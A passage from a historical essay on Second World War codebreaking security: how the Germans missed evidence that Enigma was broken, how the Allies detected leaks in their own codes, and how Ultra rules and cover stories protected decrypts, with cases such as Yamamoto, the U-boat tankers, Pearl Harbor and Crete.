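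Finally, the Germans kept the evidence in separate offices. An army officer named Kempe held the Polish papers from 1939. He was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at armed forces headquarters, and told him only that the papers proved Enigma had been broken. Fenner never saw them. According to Meyer, armed forces headquarters did not know of the Abwehr report from Washington, and the navy did not know of the Polish decrypts, although naval representatives had attended some interrogations of Polish prisoners. A 1940 order from Hitler restricted the sharing of secrets.

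Such a division can weaken an investigation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two offices each start at 2% and each hold one clue with a ratio of 5. Each office reaches about 9%. An investigator with both clues reaches 34% if the clues are independent.

Luck helped the Allies too. In 1940 the Germans arrested two Polish officers in France without learning that they had held senior posts in the Warsaw bureau. In 1943 or 1944 the officers confirmed that Poland had read Enigma for years before the war, but they had been too senior to know how. The analyst who questioned them "did not bother to get details of the Polish method", according to a colleague. The Germans concluded that the danger had passed.

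### What suspicion cost the Allies

The Germans never replaced Enigma during the war, but they made many smaller changes. The U-boat service added a fourth rotor in 1942, which multiplied the number of starting positions by 26. The navy also introduced emergency procedures that used a codeword known only to an officer on each boat, so that a captured list of settings would not be enough to read the messages. The navy meant these measures to guard against theft, but they also made the codebreakers' work much harder.

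Other changes kept messages off the radio. In late 1942 the Luftwaffe's chief signal officer, General Martini, called Enigma only 50 per cent secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. Couriers carried the orders for the Ardennes offensive of 1944.

In February 1943 a manufacturer was ready to produce a new Enigma rotor with adjustable notches, which would have made the rotors' movement much less predictable. The German authorities put off a decision because they still thought Enigma was secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended. Meyer thinks any one of several such improvements could have stopped the Allies from reading Enigma.

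Meyer uses this history to question the doctrine that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success will destroy it. The Germans had good evidence of such a success in 1939, yet the Allies went on reading Enigma for more than five years. This does not prove that Allied precautions were good, because the codebreaking survived partly through German mistakes, which no Allied commander could safely have relied on.

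### The convoy cipher

The Allies also had to work out that German naval codebreakers were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British and American navies used for Atlantic convoys. Clerks took four-figure groups from a book and disguised them with figures from a separate table, much as Soviet clerks had done in the 1920s. Heavy traffic weakened the cipher because many messages were then disguised with the same figures from the table.

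The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945), which drew on German records and interrogations, dates substantial German success in reading British naval messages to mid-February 1942. At times that year, the Germans seem to have read as much as 80% of the messages they intercepted. From early 1943 they could also read the Admiralty's signalled estimate of U-boat positions nearly every day. They used it to predict which way convoys would turn. It also gave them a chance to check whether the British knew more than radar and direction finding could explain.

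OP-20-G began to suspect a leak while reading U-boat messages. On the night of 18 February 1943, U-boat headquarters moved two patrol lines and formed a third within about half an hour, giving up an expected eastbound convoy to catch the westbound ON 166. The Allies had sent ON 166 three changes of route in Naval Cypher No. 3 on the 17th and 18th. The codebreakers warned US naval headquarters on the 26th but could not prove there was a leak. In mid-March they saw a similar move against convoy HX 229. U-boats forming a line to meet a north-eastbound convoy suddenly received orders to hurry after an eastbound one, which none of them had seen.

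According to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter of OP-20-G's history, even codebreakers who read an enemy's messages find it hard to prove that the enemy is reading their own side's. The enemy might have learned what he knows from agents, aircraft, prisoners or direction finding. Certainty requires something like a quotation that could have come from only one dispatch.

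A German message to two U-boat groups gave the position of an expected convoy at 23.30 on 6 May and its speed as 9.3 knots. Once Allied codebreakers had gained access to the US Navy's convoy files, they found a dispatch in the Allies' Naval Cypher No. 3 that put convoy HX 237 within two miles of that position at the same time and gave its speed as 9.5 knots. Naval headquarters accepted this as evidence that the Germans were reading the cypher, and a new book, Naval Cypher No. 5, replaced No. 3 on 10 June.

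The Germans had rules that should have prevented this. A bulletin captured in 1944 allowed staff to radio urgent findings from decrypts only in exceptional cases, reworded and without mention of the source. OP-20-G thought that proof might have been impossible if the Germans had followed such instructions more closely. But *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* counts three suspected or confirmed leaks in U-boat messages in April and at least 15 in May. U-boat headquarters was losing the battle and passing on everything that might help, though by then its boats could no longer make much use of it.

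The Germans had by then been reading the cipher for almost 16 months. According to the Independent's *Revealed*, Bletchley Park discovered this before 1 November 1942, at least seven months before the change. A British list, *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, includes a report about a sunken Norwegian freighter. The report reappeared in a German message four days later. But the list dates from June 1943, so it cannot show when the British first recognised each case.

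Replacing a cipher across two navies was also slow. The Admiralty changed the tables more and more often, but had no spare edition of the book for Anglo-American use. In May 1943 the US Navy Department refused a proposal to put the standard British ciphers in American escort ships. A joint cipher machine did not come into use in the North Atlantic until November.

Success may then have made the American codebreakers too suspicious. From September they saw signs that the Germans were reading No. 5 as well, and they listed cases in October and November as confirmed. But the Admiralty's review, using German records, found that the Germans had no success with No. 5. The positions in both cases were also meant for broadcast to merchant ships, whose codes the Germans could read. In the November case the Germans knew the route given to stragglers but apparently not the convoy's own new route, as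 one would expect if they had read only the merchant broadcast. The codebreakers knew about that broadcast but blamed the naval cipher because of "past experience".

### The "good source" in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, sent Washington detailed reports on British forces in North Africa. In autumn 1941, Italian agents opened the safe of the American embassy in Rome, photographed the codebook Fellers used and put it back. According to HistoryNet, the leak lasted six months and 11 days. General Erwin Rommel, who commanded the German forces in Africa, called it his "good source".

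New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* describes how Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old analyst at Bletchley Park, used Enigma decrypts to investigate the leak. The first clue was a Luftwaffe message of 24 April 1942, which credited a "particularly reliable source" with news of a planned British offensive. Later messages gave the positions of British units and details of minefields. Storey thought the source was probably a German agent. The accuracy of the reports showed that information was leaking, but the source could have been either a traitor at British headquarters or a broken code.

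According to a message deciphered on 10 June, the source had visited British units and found their training "inferior according to American ideas". This phrase was more useful for identifying the source than six weeks of accurate military detail, because a British traitor was unlikely to put it that way. Either an American was passing reports to the Germans or the Germans were reading an American code.

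Washington was slow to accept this. William Friedman, the US Army's chief cryptologist, replied that the code was already out of use and that spies were a more likely explanation. Meanwhile, Bletchley Park deciphered a German warning of British commando raids on nine airfields, too late to alert the commandos. The warning was almost a direct translation of a report from Fellers. By 16 June the Americans had confirmed that the Germans were reading his code. The head of the Secret Intelligence Service told Churchill that he had asked the Americans to change it. He added that if the Germans still received such reports under a new code, the culprit had to be a traitor in Cairo, and this kind of test might have helped the Germans discover that Enigma was being read.

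On 17 June the War Department wrote a telegram ordering Fellers to change codes, but the commercial company responsible for transmitting it failed to send it. Rommel took Tobruk on the 21st. Fellers then reported that if Rommel meant to take the Nile Delta, now was the time, and Rommel's side read this too. According to New Lines Magazine, the source went silent on 24 or 25 June, just after Rommel had advanced into Egypt. Others date the change of code to the 29th. The earlier date fits the fact that the Italian chief of staff learned of an American plan to send an armoured division to Egypt, but not of its cancellation late on the 25th.

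The leak therefore continued for two months after the first clue, and for about two weeks after the phrase about American ideas. The lost telegram caused one of those two weeks of delay. If it had gone out on time, Rommel would have lost his source before Tobruk fell, and might not have risked advancing into Egypt. Because the telegram was late, he had already advanced when the British decided on 25 June to make their main stand at El Alamein, where he ran into a South African division he did not know existed.

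## The rules for acting on Ultra

The Germans revealed that they were reading the convoy cipher and Fellers's reports by repeating details too exactly in their own messages. The Allies tried to avoid this mistake with Ultra by controlling who received it, how it travelled and what commanders did with it. Their fullest rules for the war in Europe are in "Security Instruction B". The US War Department agreed the text with the British and issued it on 15 March 1944, and it took effect on 1 April. The US Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB) reprinted the instruction in its post-war review of how the two countries had handled such intelligence.

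### One message and its route

Early one morning, the headquarters of an American tactical air command, which supported an army on the ground, learned from Ultra that the Germans had gathered many vehicles in woods near Marburg. The information had come through Hut 3, the section of Bletchley Park that turned German army and air force decrypts into reports.

According to a history of Hut 3 on the website Codes and Ciphers, the head of the watch or his deputy sorted incoming decrypts by urgency, watchkeepers repaired errors in the German text and translated it, and a military, naval or air adviser then drafted a signal to the headquarters concerned. In an account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley*, the adviser also evaluated the message and added comments. Hut 3 kept to factual reporting and left wider estimates of German intentions to others.

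Radio operators sent the signal in a cipher reserved for Ultra. Under Security Instruction B, this had to be a one-time table or a special setting of a cipher machine that both countries' experts considered secure. At the receiving headquarters, a Special Liaison Unit (SLU) deciphered the signal. Winterbotham had formed these units, according to Crypto Museum's *Frederick Winterbotham*. Their staff were mostly British, and they remained under the control of GC&CS rather than the general they served. The encyclopaedia entry *Hut 3* gives totals of about 40 SLUs by the end of the war and about 100,000 signals sent to commands.

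The secure ciphers caused delays. Army headquarters had to use one-time pads because there had been some danger during the North African campaign that the enemy would overrun a headquarters and capture a cipher machine. The rule stayed in force in north-western Europe, where this was much less likely. A unit with a machine could handle at least three times as many messages as one with pads, and poor reception did more damage to messages enciphered on pads. An SLU officer who had used both complained that the forward headquarters, which most needed speed, had the slower system. His complaint appears in a summary of wartime experience that was compiled after Germany's surrender and is now in the NSA's records.

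American field commands that received Ultra also had specialists to handle it. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, set out this system in a letter to General Eisenhower, the Allied commander in Europe, on 15 March 1944. Each command would have at least one officer trained at GC&CS, who had to evaluate the messages, explain them to the commander and authorised staff, combine them with other intelligence, and advise on how to use them without endangering the source.

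About 28 men did this work in Europe. Only two were regular soldiers, and lawyers were the largest group among the rest. A specialist usually worked in a guarded tent, van or trailer, and briefed the authorised officers for 15 to 30 minutes each morning. Some had false titles, such as "Russian Liaison", to satisfy curious colleagues.

In the Marburg case, the chief of staff and the senior air intelligence officer ordered a reconnaissance flight whose route included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, which gave the command a source it could mention. It then redirected a nearby squadron of fighter-bombers. By the end of the day, the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks and armoured cars.

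Headquarters kept the original message only briefly. Under Winterbotham's rule, quoted by a veteran's son in Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021), an SLU officer personally delivered each message to the commander or a designated member of his staff. At American headquarters the recipient was normally the specialist, who signed for every message and afterwards destroyed it or returned it to the SLU for destruction. Under Security Instruction B, commanders below the level of an army group (a headquarters controlling several armies) could keep messages only for a matter of hours, with the limit depending on how close they were to the enemy.

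### Security Instruction B

The instruction lists four ways in which the Germans might discover that the Allies were reading their messages: a captured document, an intercepted signal, a prisoner's remark, or an "ill-considered action" based on Ultra. Most of the rules guard against one of these.

At an army headquarters, the commander, his chief of staff and the heads of intelligence and operations could receive Ultra. A corps, the next level down, could receive it only if it was operating independently and the army group commander had special authority to include it. Every recipient had to read the rules and sign a statement that he understood the penalties for breaking secrecy during or after the war.

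Commanders could apply to add officers to the lists of Ultra recipients, so the lists sometimes grew. An American visitor to the 15th Army Group in Italy found about 16 recipients. More than half were intelligence staff, and very few of the others saw an original message.

A commander who acted on Ultra had to camouflage the action so that the enemy could not conclude that it was "based on Ultra Intelligence alone". A "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. Commanders could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed, at sea or on land, without also using appropriate air or land reconnaissance.

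Commanders often needed to pass information from Ultra to units that were not allowed to receive it. They had to turn it into an order that would not reveal its origin if the enemy captured or intercepted it. The order could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that Ultra had revealed. Officers briefing pilots could give them only details that were essential to the mission and that an ordinary source, such as reconnaissance, might have supplied. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), the equivalent rules for the Pacific and Asia, explain that the enemy might capture the pilot.

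The drafters considered it "highly undesirable" to move an officer who knew Ultra well to a job in which the enemy might capture him, but they did not ban it. They were stricter about the SLUs, which commanders could never send anywhere with a probable risk of capture.

The rule on tactical advantage barred a commander from endangering Ultra for a brief local gain, but did not cover a gain that might decide a campaign. "Any risk" was also hard to apply, because almost every use of a secret source carries some risk. The reconnaissance rule was more practical, since an officer could easily check whether an aircraft had flown.

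But reconnaissance works as cover only if the enemy notices it or has reason to assume that it took place. The 1944 rule does not include this condition. Under the rules that the War Department issued in August 1945 for lower-grade signals intelligence, however, commanders should carry out reconnaissance early enough, and in such a way, that the enemy would believe the attack was based on it.

### Five methods of disguise

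The USCIB review lists five main ways of protecting signals intelligence. Field officers' reports contain examples of most of them:

- Reconnaissance before an attack. Before its assault on the Siegfried Line, the US Third Army collected the locations of German battle headquarters from Ultra. It then confirmed them with aerial photographs and prisoners' statements, and aircraft bombed them.
- Attribution to another kind of source, such as a prisoner, a sighting, or a real or invented agent. The French First Army fought under an American army group but could not be told about Ultra. When something was urgent, the Americans usually managed to put together "an approximately correct story" from agents' reports and reconnaissance.
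- Attribution to lower-grade signals intelligence, which British and American officers called "Y". Intercepted radio traffic showed that ordinary German fighters were in the air whenever jets were flying. Ultra explained that they were protecting the jets during take-off and landing. The intelligence staff could then publish this as their own guess from the radio traffic.
- Conclusions without a source, in documents for wider circulation. In Italy, staff who knew from Ultra that a particular division was moving to the front might write that recent German losses made reinforcement likely. They would then name five divisions that could come, including the right one.
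- Operational orders that leave out the intelligence behind them. An order might tell troops to stay in close contact with the enemy on a certain hill, and to attack if he showed signs of withdrawing. The commander already knew that the enemy would withdraw at dusk.

The last example comes from Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943), a letter about simpler German codes rather than Ultra. Its main purpose was to stop officers from attributing intercepted information to a "reliable source". By May 1943 the Germans knew what this phrase meant. A euphemism used for only one source soon identifies that source. The same kind of phrase in a Luftwaffe message had first alerted Bletchley Park to the leak in Cairo.

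The letter also suggests phrases such as "Photo interpretation shows", but does not require that anyone had taken a photograph. An American officer who studied the practice in Italy, however, noted that cover from photographs or prisoners had to be genuine. This rule is safer because an officer who did not know about Ultra might ask to see the photograph.

### Ultra as a guide to other sources

American specialists found that Ultra was usually more valuable as a check on other intelligence than as a direct source of targets. Their headquarters received masses of reports from prisoners, agents, aircraft and radio interception, many of them wrong or ambiguous, and Ultra helped them pick out the correct ones. In a report from the War Department's office in England, which USCIB quotes, Ultra is "the guide and the censor" of conclusions from open intelligence, which meant anything less secret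 than Ultra.

In one case from Normandy, a captured German pilot said his unit was based near a town called Essay. An American intelligence officer had heard of an airfield at Lessay but not one at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay immediately. The Ultra specialist at the headquarters above him remembered a message that placed German fighters at Essay and Lonrai. He also knew from Ultra that Lessay's airfield was now full of trenches and ploughed ground.

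The headquarters advised against bombing Lessay and ordered photographs of the area the prisoner had described. The photographs showed airfields at Essay and Lonrai, and a third at Barville that had not appeared in Ultra. Aircraft attacked all three the next day. The prisoner's statement and the photographs were genuine, and together they fully explained the attack.

Ultra also helped analysts of German radio traffic. They could usually tell from direction finding which group of airfields a unit was using, but seldom which airfield if several were close together. Ultra identified the airfield, and the analysts could then make what the Ninth Air Force's specialist called another accurate "guess". He thought Ultra had affected their estimates almost every day of the previous year.

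Sometimes Ultra was mainly valuable for showing that other sources were wrong. At Brest, it showed that the Americans had estimated the German garrison's strength 50% too low, and a prisoner count confirmed this within a week. Around Colmar, agents kept reporting large German forces. Ultra contradicted them, and the US Seventh Army avoided committing far more troops than it needed.

This use of Ultra is safer than a sudden attack because the published conclusion rests on real evidence from another source. It still carries some risk, because ambiguous evidence should sometimes mislead an analyst who has no other source. An enemy who captured a long series of summaries might wonder why the analysts guessed right so often.

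It can also be hard to persuade colleagues who don't know the real reason for a conclusion. The Americans estimated that the German forces facing the French First Army had about a quarter of its strength, while the French believed the Germans were four times as strong as the French army. The French protested indignantly for about six months before they began to trust the American figures.

The specialists warned against relying on Ultra alone. Luard, an officer in the Mediterranean, thought it could mislead an inexperienced reader as often as it helped him. Specialists therefore also had to study prisoners' statements, photographs and radio intelligence, both to interpret Ultra and to know what each source could plausibly have revealed.

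Ultra could also show the Allies how well they were keeping other secrets. According to the NSA summary, the specialists at two army groups kept maps of where the Germans thought Allied units were, and used them to decide which units the press could safely mention. After the landings in southern France, Ultra suggested that the Germans had mistaken Task Force Butler, an American force far behind their lines, for guerrillas, so the Allies did not tell the press about the force.

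### Exceptions and other kinds of cover

In a few cases, Allied air superiority made special cover unnecessary. At one stage, tactical air commands were attacking inhabited places about a dozen miles behind the German front every day. If Ultra showed that a German division was assembling in a village, the staff could add that village to the next formation's list of targets. The Germans had little reason to find one more attack suspicious. However, the practice is hard to reconcile with the written rule on reconnaissance.

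Another method was to attack extra targets. In a message in March 1945, the German commander in the west refused a request for ammunition because only two factories were making medium field howitzer shells for the whole front. The Allies knew of these factories but had not realised how important they were. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed them within hours of receiving the message, and bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover.

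USCIB's five methods do not include such decoys, but the Pacific rules of July 1944 allowed "other suitable camouflage measures" as an alternative to reconnaissance. Bombing a target mainly to mislead the enemy endangers the aircrews and anyone on the ground.

Putting an SLU on every flagship was impractical, so the Admiralty ran its own Ultra service. In the Atlantic, the US Navy sent commanders at sea estimates of U-boat positions, supposedly based on direction finding, without telling them that it was reading U-boat messages. In the Pacific, American submarine commanders received specific information in secure ciphers. The senders disguised the wording and often added American slang to make it look less like a translation from Japanese. Only one or two officers on each submarine saw the information.

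USCIB overstated the success of the disguise in the Atlantic when it concluded that no suspicion of the truth ever reached the enemy. The Abwehr's report from Washington in August 1943 is evidence against that conclusion.

### From agents' reports to written rules

The Allies first disguised Ultra as reports from an invented spy. They began reading current Enigma messages in January 1940. Sale's *The Birth of SIGINT in Bletchley Park* explains that a small section at Bletchley Park translated the messages and rewrote them as agents' reports, which went to the Secret Intelligence Service in London. The imaginary agent became known as Boniface. But the intelligence staffs of the armed forces had a very low opinion of the service's real agents, so they paid little attention to the reports, even though they were extremely accurate.

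Tiltman later told the American reviewers that the reports had three kinds of reader. Officials who knew the secret used the reports properly. Others guessed the secret and sometimes used the reports improperly, and GC&CS had no control over them because they had not officially been told. A third group believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

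A cover story only has to be believable to work on an enemy, but if colleagues are told it too, it also has to give them a reason to trust the information. Naming an unknown spy as the source gave them no such reason.

According to Tiltman, the British stopped presenting decrypts in this way by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons rather than because the cover had failed. The name Boniface lasted longer, and the National Archives catalogue lists a file of intelligence passed to Churchill, dated 29 April 1945, as *BONIFACE reports*.

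The Americans had already seen the harm that excessive secrecy could do. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Army and Navy shared "Magic", the decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages, with very few people. A congressional committee later found that many policymakers in Washington had been unaware of the most relevant information about Japan. It thought careful paraphrasing could have protected the source. Both services changed their rules soon after the attack, and by May 1943 the American rules were almost identical to the British ones.

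That month, GC&CS and the War Department agreed to exchange intelligence from German, Italian and Japanese military ciphers. The British rules that the Americans accepted (War Department, 1943) already contained the ban on risking Ultra for a momentary tactical advantage, the reconnaissance rule, and the limits on orders and pilots' briefings, in almost the same words as in 1944. Recipients learned from a separate section that Ultra came from enemy ciphers, and had to burn that section after reading it. Some readers therefore knew the real source while others were still receiving reports attributed to Boniface.

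The 1944 version introduced more detailed lists of recipients, the rule about moving officers to dangerous posts, and a single code word, Ultra, in place of several. The earlier rules had banned any reference to Ultra in summaries, but staff could now summarize Ultra if they gave the summaries the same protection as the original messages. They could also put information about German units into ordinary secret documents once enough time had passed that it could have come from another source. The rules on taking action stayed broadly the same, at least from 1943, but the others changed. The veteran's son whom Macfilos published was therefore only partly right to believe that the principles never varied during the war.

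In a popular story, the British invented another agent, a spy in Naples. After sinking supply ships bound from Italy to North Africa, they supposedly radioed him their thanks in a cipher they expected the Germans to read. The story goes back at least to Winterbotham's memoir.

The trick is plausible, since USCIB's list includes "manufactured" agents' reports. But those reports were for Allied readers, and none of the rules of 1943 to 1945 provides for a false message meant for the enemy to intercept. Without a copy of the signal or an Axis record of reading it, the trick remains only a possibility, because the story depends on a witness who was wrong about Coventry.

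### Were the rules adequate?

USCIB judged that the late-war rules were sound, that officers could carry them out, and that they protected the sources while allowing "maximum operational usage" of the intelligence. The attacks at Marburg and Essay support the view that the rules were workable, since in both cases staff found genuine cover and still attacked within about a day.

The claim that Ultra was put to maximum use is doubtful. Some armies and their supporting air commands had to share an SLU even when their headquarters were many miles apart. Specialists lost time driving to collect messages, which they could do only once a day. According to the NSA summary, these delays may sometimes have prevented anyone from using the information. In the Pacific, the commander and intelligence chief of the US XXIV Corps wanted to see Ultra for themselves. The specialist serving with them expected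 corps headquarters to oppose any policy that made it rely on the "vaguer" version in operational orders.

It is harder to judge how well the rules protected Ultra. The specialists found good security fairly easy to achieve but perfect security impossible. Their hardest task was to stop recipients from acting on Ultra without cover. Commanders, who were responsible for winning battles, sometimes found the temptation "well-nigh irresistible". Daily reminders and orders from higher headquarters proved "somewhat inadequate", and nobody could check every tactical order and conversation. One specialist put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five simple rules.

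These men saw how commanders behaved each day, so their account deserves more weight on this point than the board's general conclusion. The board also relied heavily on reports from people who had run the system and had little chance to see what the Germans suspected.

Ultra's survival cannot show whether cover mattered, since German mistakes also protected it. Comparing German reactions to attacks with and without cover would be more informative. The German navy tightened its cipher settings after the sinkings without cover in the Indian Ocean in March 1944. This suggests that cover mattered, although a single case cannot show how much.

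## Wartime cases in which the rules were strained

The Allies sometimes used decrypts more boldly than the 1944 regulations would have allowed, and at other times guarded them so closely that the intelligence did little good. Few wartime cases meet all four conditions of the Coventry story (a known target, a useful response, probable exposure and no believable cover), but one or two come close.

### Admiral Yamamoto, April 1943

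On 14 April 1943, American listening stations picked up a message in JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code. It gave the timetable for a visit to bases near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands, by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. Codebreakers read part of it quickly and needed another 18 hours for a fuller version (Cox, *Operation Vengeance*, 2018). Yamamoto would fly from Rabaul on the 18th with two bombers and six fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Japanese commander in the area was furious that anyone had radioed so much detail so near the front.

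Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, discussed the message with his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. Layton knew Yamamoto personally and thought that Japan had no other admiral of his stature. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the worst outcome they had to consider was that the Japanese would quickly work out that the Americans were reading JN-25. Nimitz ordered the attack. Some accounts say that President Roosevelt or the navy secretary, Frank Knox, took part in the decision, but Cox finds no document that shows Roosevelt was involved, and nobody has found the message that Knox supposedly sent.

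Sixteen long-range fighters flew a roundabout 600-mile route from Guadalcanal and met the Japanese aircraft on time. They shot down both bombers, killing Yamamoto, and lost one fighter.

The pilots' commanders had told them that Australian coast watchers near Rabaul had supplied the information. Such watchers existed, and the Americans later gave the public a similar story. But the fighters had left Guadalcanal before Yamamoto took off, so they could not have been responding to a report of his departure. A Japanese investigator who assumed the fighters flew the direct route, about 400 miles, might still have found the story barely possible.

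The pilots soon guessed the real source, and some of them talked. Only the month before, according to Bray's *Ultra in the Atlantic* (1994), the navy had tightened its rules by ordering staff to put a special marking on everything obtained from codebreaking. The navy was so angry about the loose talk that it reduced the mission commander's proposed Medal of Honor to a Navy Cross.

Yamamoto's death badly hurt Japanese morale, as Layton had predicted. The military gain is harder to measure. Yamamoto had also planned the disastrous operation at Midway, and Japan had lost about 55 aircraft for little result in the air offensive he had just ended.

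The Japanese navy kept using JN-25, changing the codebooks from time to time, and the Americans kept breaking it. The Japanese may have kept the code partly because they could blame the army's communications instead. The staff officer responsible for the message distrusted those communications and had ordered that it not be sent through them, but it was. The true story reached the newspapers in September 1945, when the N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End* reported that the Americans had broken the code.

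This case comes close to a real dilemma because Nimitz knew the target and could reach it, but the interception was very hard to explain as luck and the cover was weak.

### The U-boat tankers, 1943

Most German submarines in the Atlantic were too small to stay there long. The US Navy Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952) gives an average patrol of 16 to 20 days, which refuelling at sea could extend to up to 36 days. The Germans therefore built supply submarines, nicknamed "milk cows", which met other U-boats in remote parts of the ocean. U-boat headquarters arranged these meetings by radio, so the Allies could learn the positions by decrypting Enigma messages.

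In the spring of 1943 the Americans proposed to attack the meetings. Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, objected. In a message quoted by Weapons and Warfare, he wrote that if Enigma intelligence failed at that time, shipping losses would rise by "anything from 50 to 100%".

*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, by Beesly, Rohwer and colleagues, gives figures that make his estimate plausible. In late 1941, when the Allies were reading U-boat messages with short delays, the Germans intercepted 18% of North Atlantic convoys. In the second half of 1942, when the Allies could not read the messages, the Germans intercepted 34% with only a few more U-boats. The share rose by almost 90%, although an intercepted convoy did not always lose ships.

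At the end of May, Admiral Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the main convoy routes, so losing Enigma would have endangered fewer ships, at least for a while. The Allies also had more escort carriers, small aircraft carriers whose planes could search the middle of the ocean. The Operations Evaluation Group found that decrypts had promptly revealed several refuelling meetings that spring, but the Allies had not acted on them, either because they lacked the forces or because they wanted to protect the source. That summer they seem to have used all the intelligence they had.

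The historian Clay Blair, quoted in *WWII Myths* (2012), writes that the Allies sank nine of the twelve tankers at sea that summer, but only two with the help of decrypts. Many of the others were sunk by aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, or by carrier planes after Dönitz had ordered U-boats to stay on the surface and fight. Many books say that Enigma allowed the Allies to destroy the tanker fleet, which Blair calls a myth.

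Blair's figure comes from the 1952 study, which is more cautious. The Allies sank ten tankers at their stations during the war, and in five cases decrypts came quickly enough to have led them there. Two of the five cases date from the summer of 1943. The study does not prove that commanders used the decrypts in any of the five. It also mentions U-847, a long-range submarine serving as a tanker, which American aircraft sank in August soon after headquarters had ordered her to refuel nine boats. Counting her would raise Blair's two to three.

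The study also tries to measure the effect of decrypts on all U-boats in part of the mid-Atlantic from June to mid-September 1943. When a recent decrypt had revealed a boat's position, its chance of being attacked was 3.7% a day, compared with 2.1% for other boats. Its chance of being sunk was 2.0% a day, compared with 0.6%. The figures for boats whose positions were known rest on only nine attacks and five sinkings. Boats gathered around a tanker may also have been easier to find by other means.

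In July the codebreakers were usually reading messages at least two weeks late, yet American carriers still found several groups of U-boats. The Allies had learned from earlier decrypts how refuelling worked, so they could guess that a burst of radio traffic from a small area meant a meeting. Enigma decrypts had therefore helped only indirectly with the July attacks, which may have been what made the German navy suspicious in early August.

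The cover for these attacks varied. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's submarine tracking room, had learned the work in London from his British counterpart, Rodger Winn. According to HistoryNet, he saw there how sparingly the British used Ultra. But in a talk printed by Beesly and colleagues, Knowles admitted that his own side once "skated on some pretty thin ice" when it attacked a tanker and a group of other boats in a remote part of the South Atlantic. The only cover was a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial direction-finding fix, and Winn sent him a signal that read "Too true to be good".

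As Knowles remembered it in 1977, the attack sank the tanker and two of the other boats. The commander of a surviving U-boat then questioned the security of German communications, but his superiors trusted their cipher. Knowles gave no date for the attack. He thought the British had been cleverer with Ultra and the Americans more daring, but added that the British had much more to lose.

### Pearl Harbor

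Before the attack of 7 December 1941, none of the Magic decrypts of Japan's diplomatic messages named Pearl Harbor as a target. But in one that Washington translated in October, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in the harbour by area. Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, the commanders in Hawaii, did not receive this decrypt, though they did receive a general warning of war in late November.

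In passages that USCIB reprints, the congressional committee on the attack found that officials had considered the breaking of the codes "of more importance than the information obtained from decoded traffic", which it called a "rather specious premise". The committee pointed out that the government already trusted many technicians, translators and clerks with Magic, and could have trusted senior officials just as much. It recommended that in future commanders receive crucial intelligence with the best estimate of what it meant.

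The officials had some reason to worry about leaks. In the spring of 1941, the German embassy in Washington reported that the Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic cipher, and Berlin warned the Japanese. Tokyo investigated but kept the cipher. Every additional reader might have caused another leak, but sending paraphrases to Kimmel and Short would have added only a few readers.

Officials were also less strict in other cases. In USCIB's review, the writer recalled that in June 1941 the Americans and British agreed to warn Moscow of the coming German invasion, using information from Japanese diplomatic messages, but he found no record of this.

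The committee's criticism does not show that Magic could have prevented the attack, because the Americans did not know the target. Sharing the message about the harbour with Kimmel was not a real dilemma either, because Japan could not have seen him reading it and would hardly have found a fleet alert strange when war was so close.

Secrecy could leave commanders ignorant at sea too. Under the American system, operational commands did not know that Ultra existed. When Knowles's office sent a convoy of fuel tankers south of the Azores to avoid U-boats, the escort commander turned north to refuel in calmer water. Knowles learned of the change too late to stop him, and recalled that only two tankers reached port. Knowing the reason for the route would have given the commander a strong argument against turning north, though Knowles does not say it would have changed his mind.

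Sharing intelligence did not always ensure that it was used. In the winter of 1941–42, British trackers detected the coming U-boat offensive off the American coast and warned Washington. The US Navy made little use of the warning because it had no centre like the Admiralty's for acting on such intelligence.

### Crete, May 1941

General Bernard Freyberg took command of the Allied garrison on Crete at the end of April 1941. On 13 May he received a summary of the German invasion plan, drawn from decrypted Enigma messages. The plan was for parachute troops to seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, and for other troops to follow by air and sea. The attack began on 20 May. German troops gained a foothold in a riverbed west of Maleme airfield, which the garrison had left almost undefended. They took the airfield the next day and flew in reinforcements, and by the end of the month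 the Allies were evacuating the island.

In a 1991 biography of Freyberg, his son Paul offered a new explanation. Paul wrote that his father had wanted to move troops to the exposed side of Maleme, but that his superior in Cairo, General Archibald Wavell, had forbidden him to act on Ultra alone. Freyberg died in 1963, when Ultra was still secret, so he could not have defended himself in public.

The claim depends largely on what Freyberg told his son, and other historians have doubted it. Churchill had suggested sending an officer to show Freyberg the actual decrypts, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on using them. However, Wavell might have been stricter than Churchill.

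Antony Beevor, in *Crete: The Battle and the Resistance* (1991), argues that Freyberg misread the intelligence and worried too much about an invasion by sea. On 21 May Freyberg received a signal that mentioned an attack on the town of Canea and, separately, a landing from small ships. Beevor thinks he read the two as a single seaborne attack on Canea. Freyberg kept troops there to meet it, which delayed and weakened that night's counter-attack at Maleme.

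Beevor's explanation better fits Freyberg's decisions during the battle. It does not rule out an earlier order from Wavell, which might explain why the riverbed was still undefended on the 20th.

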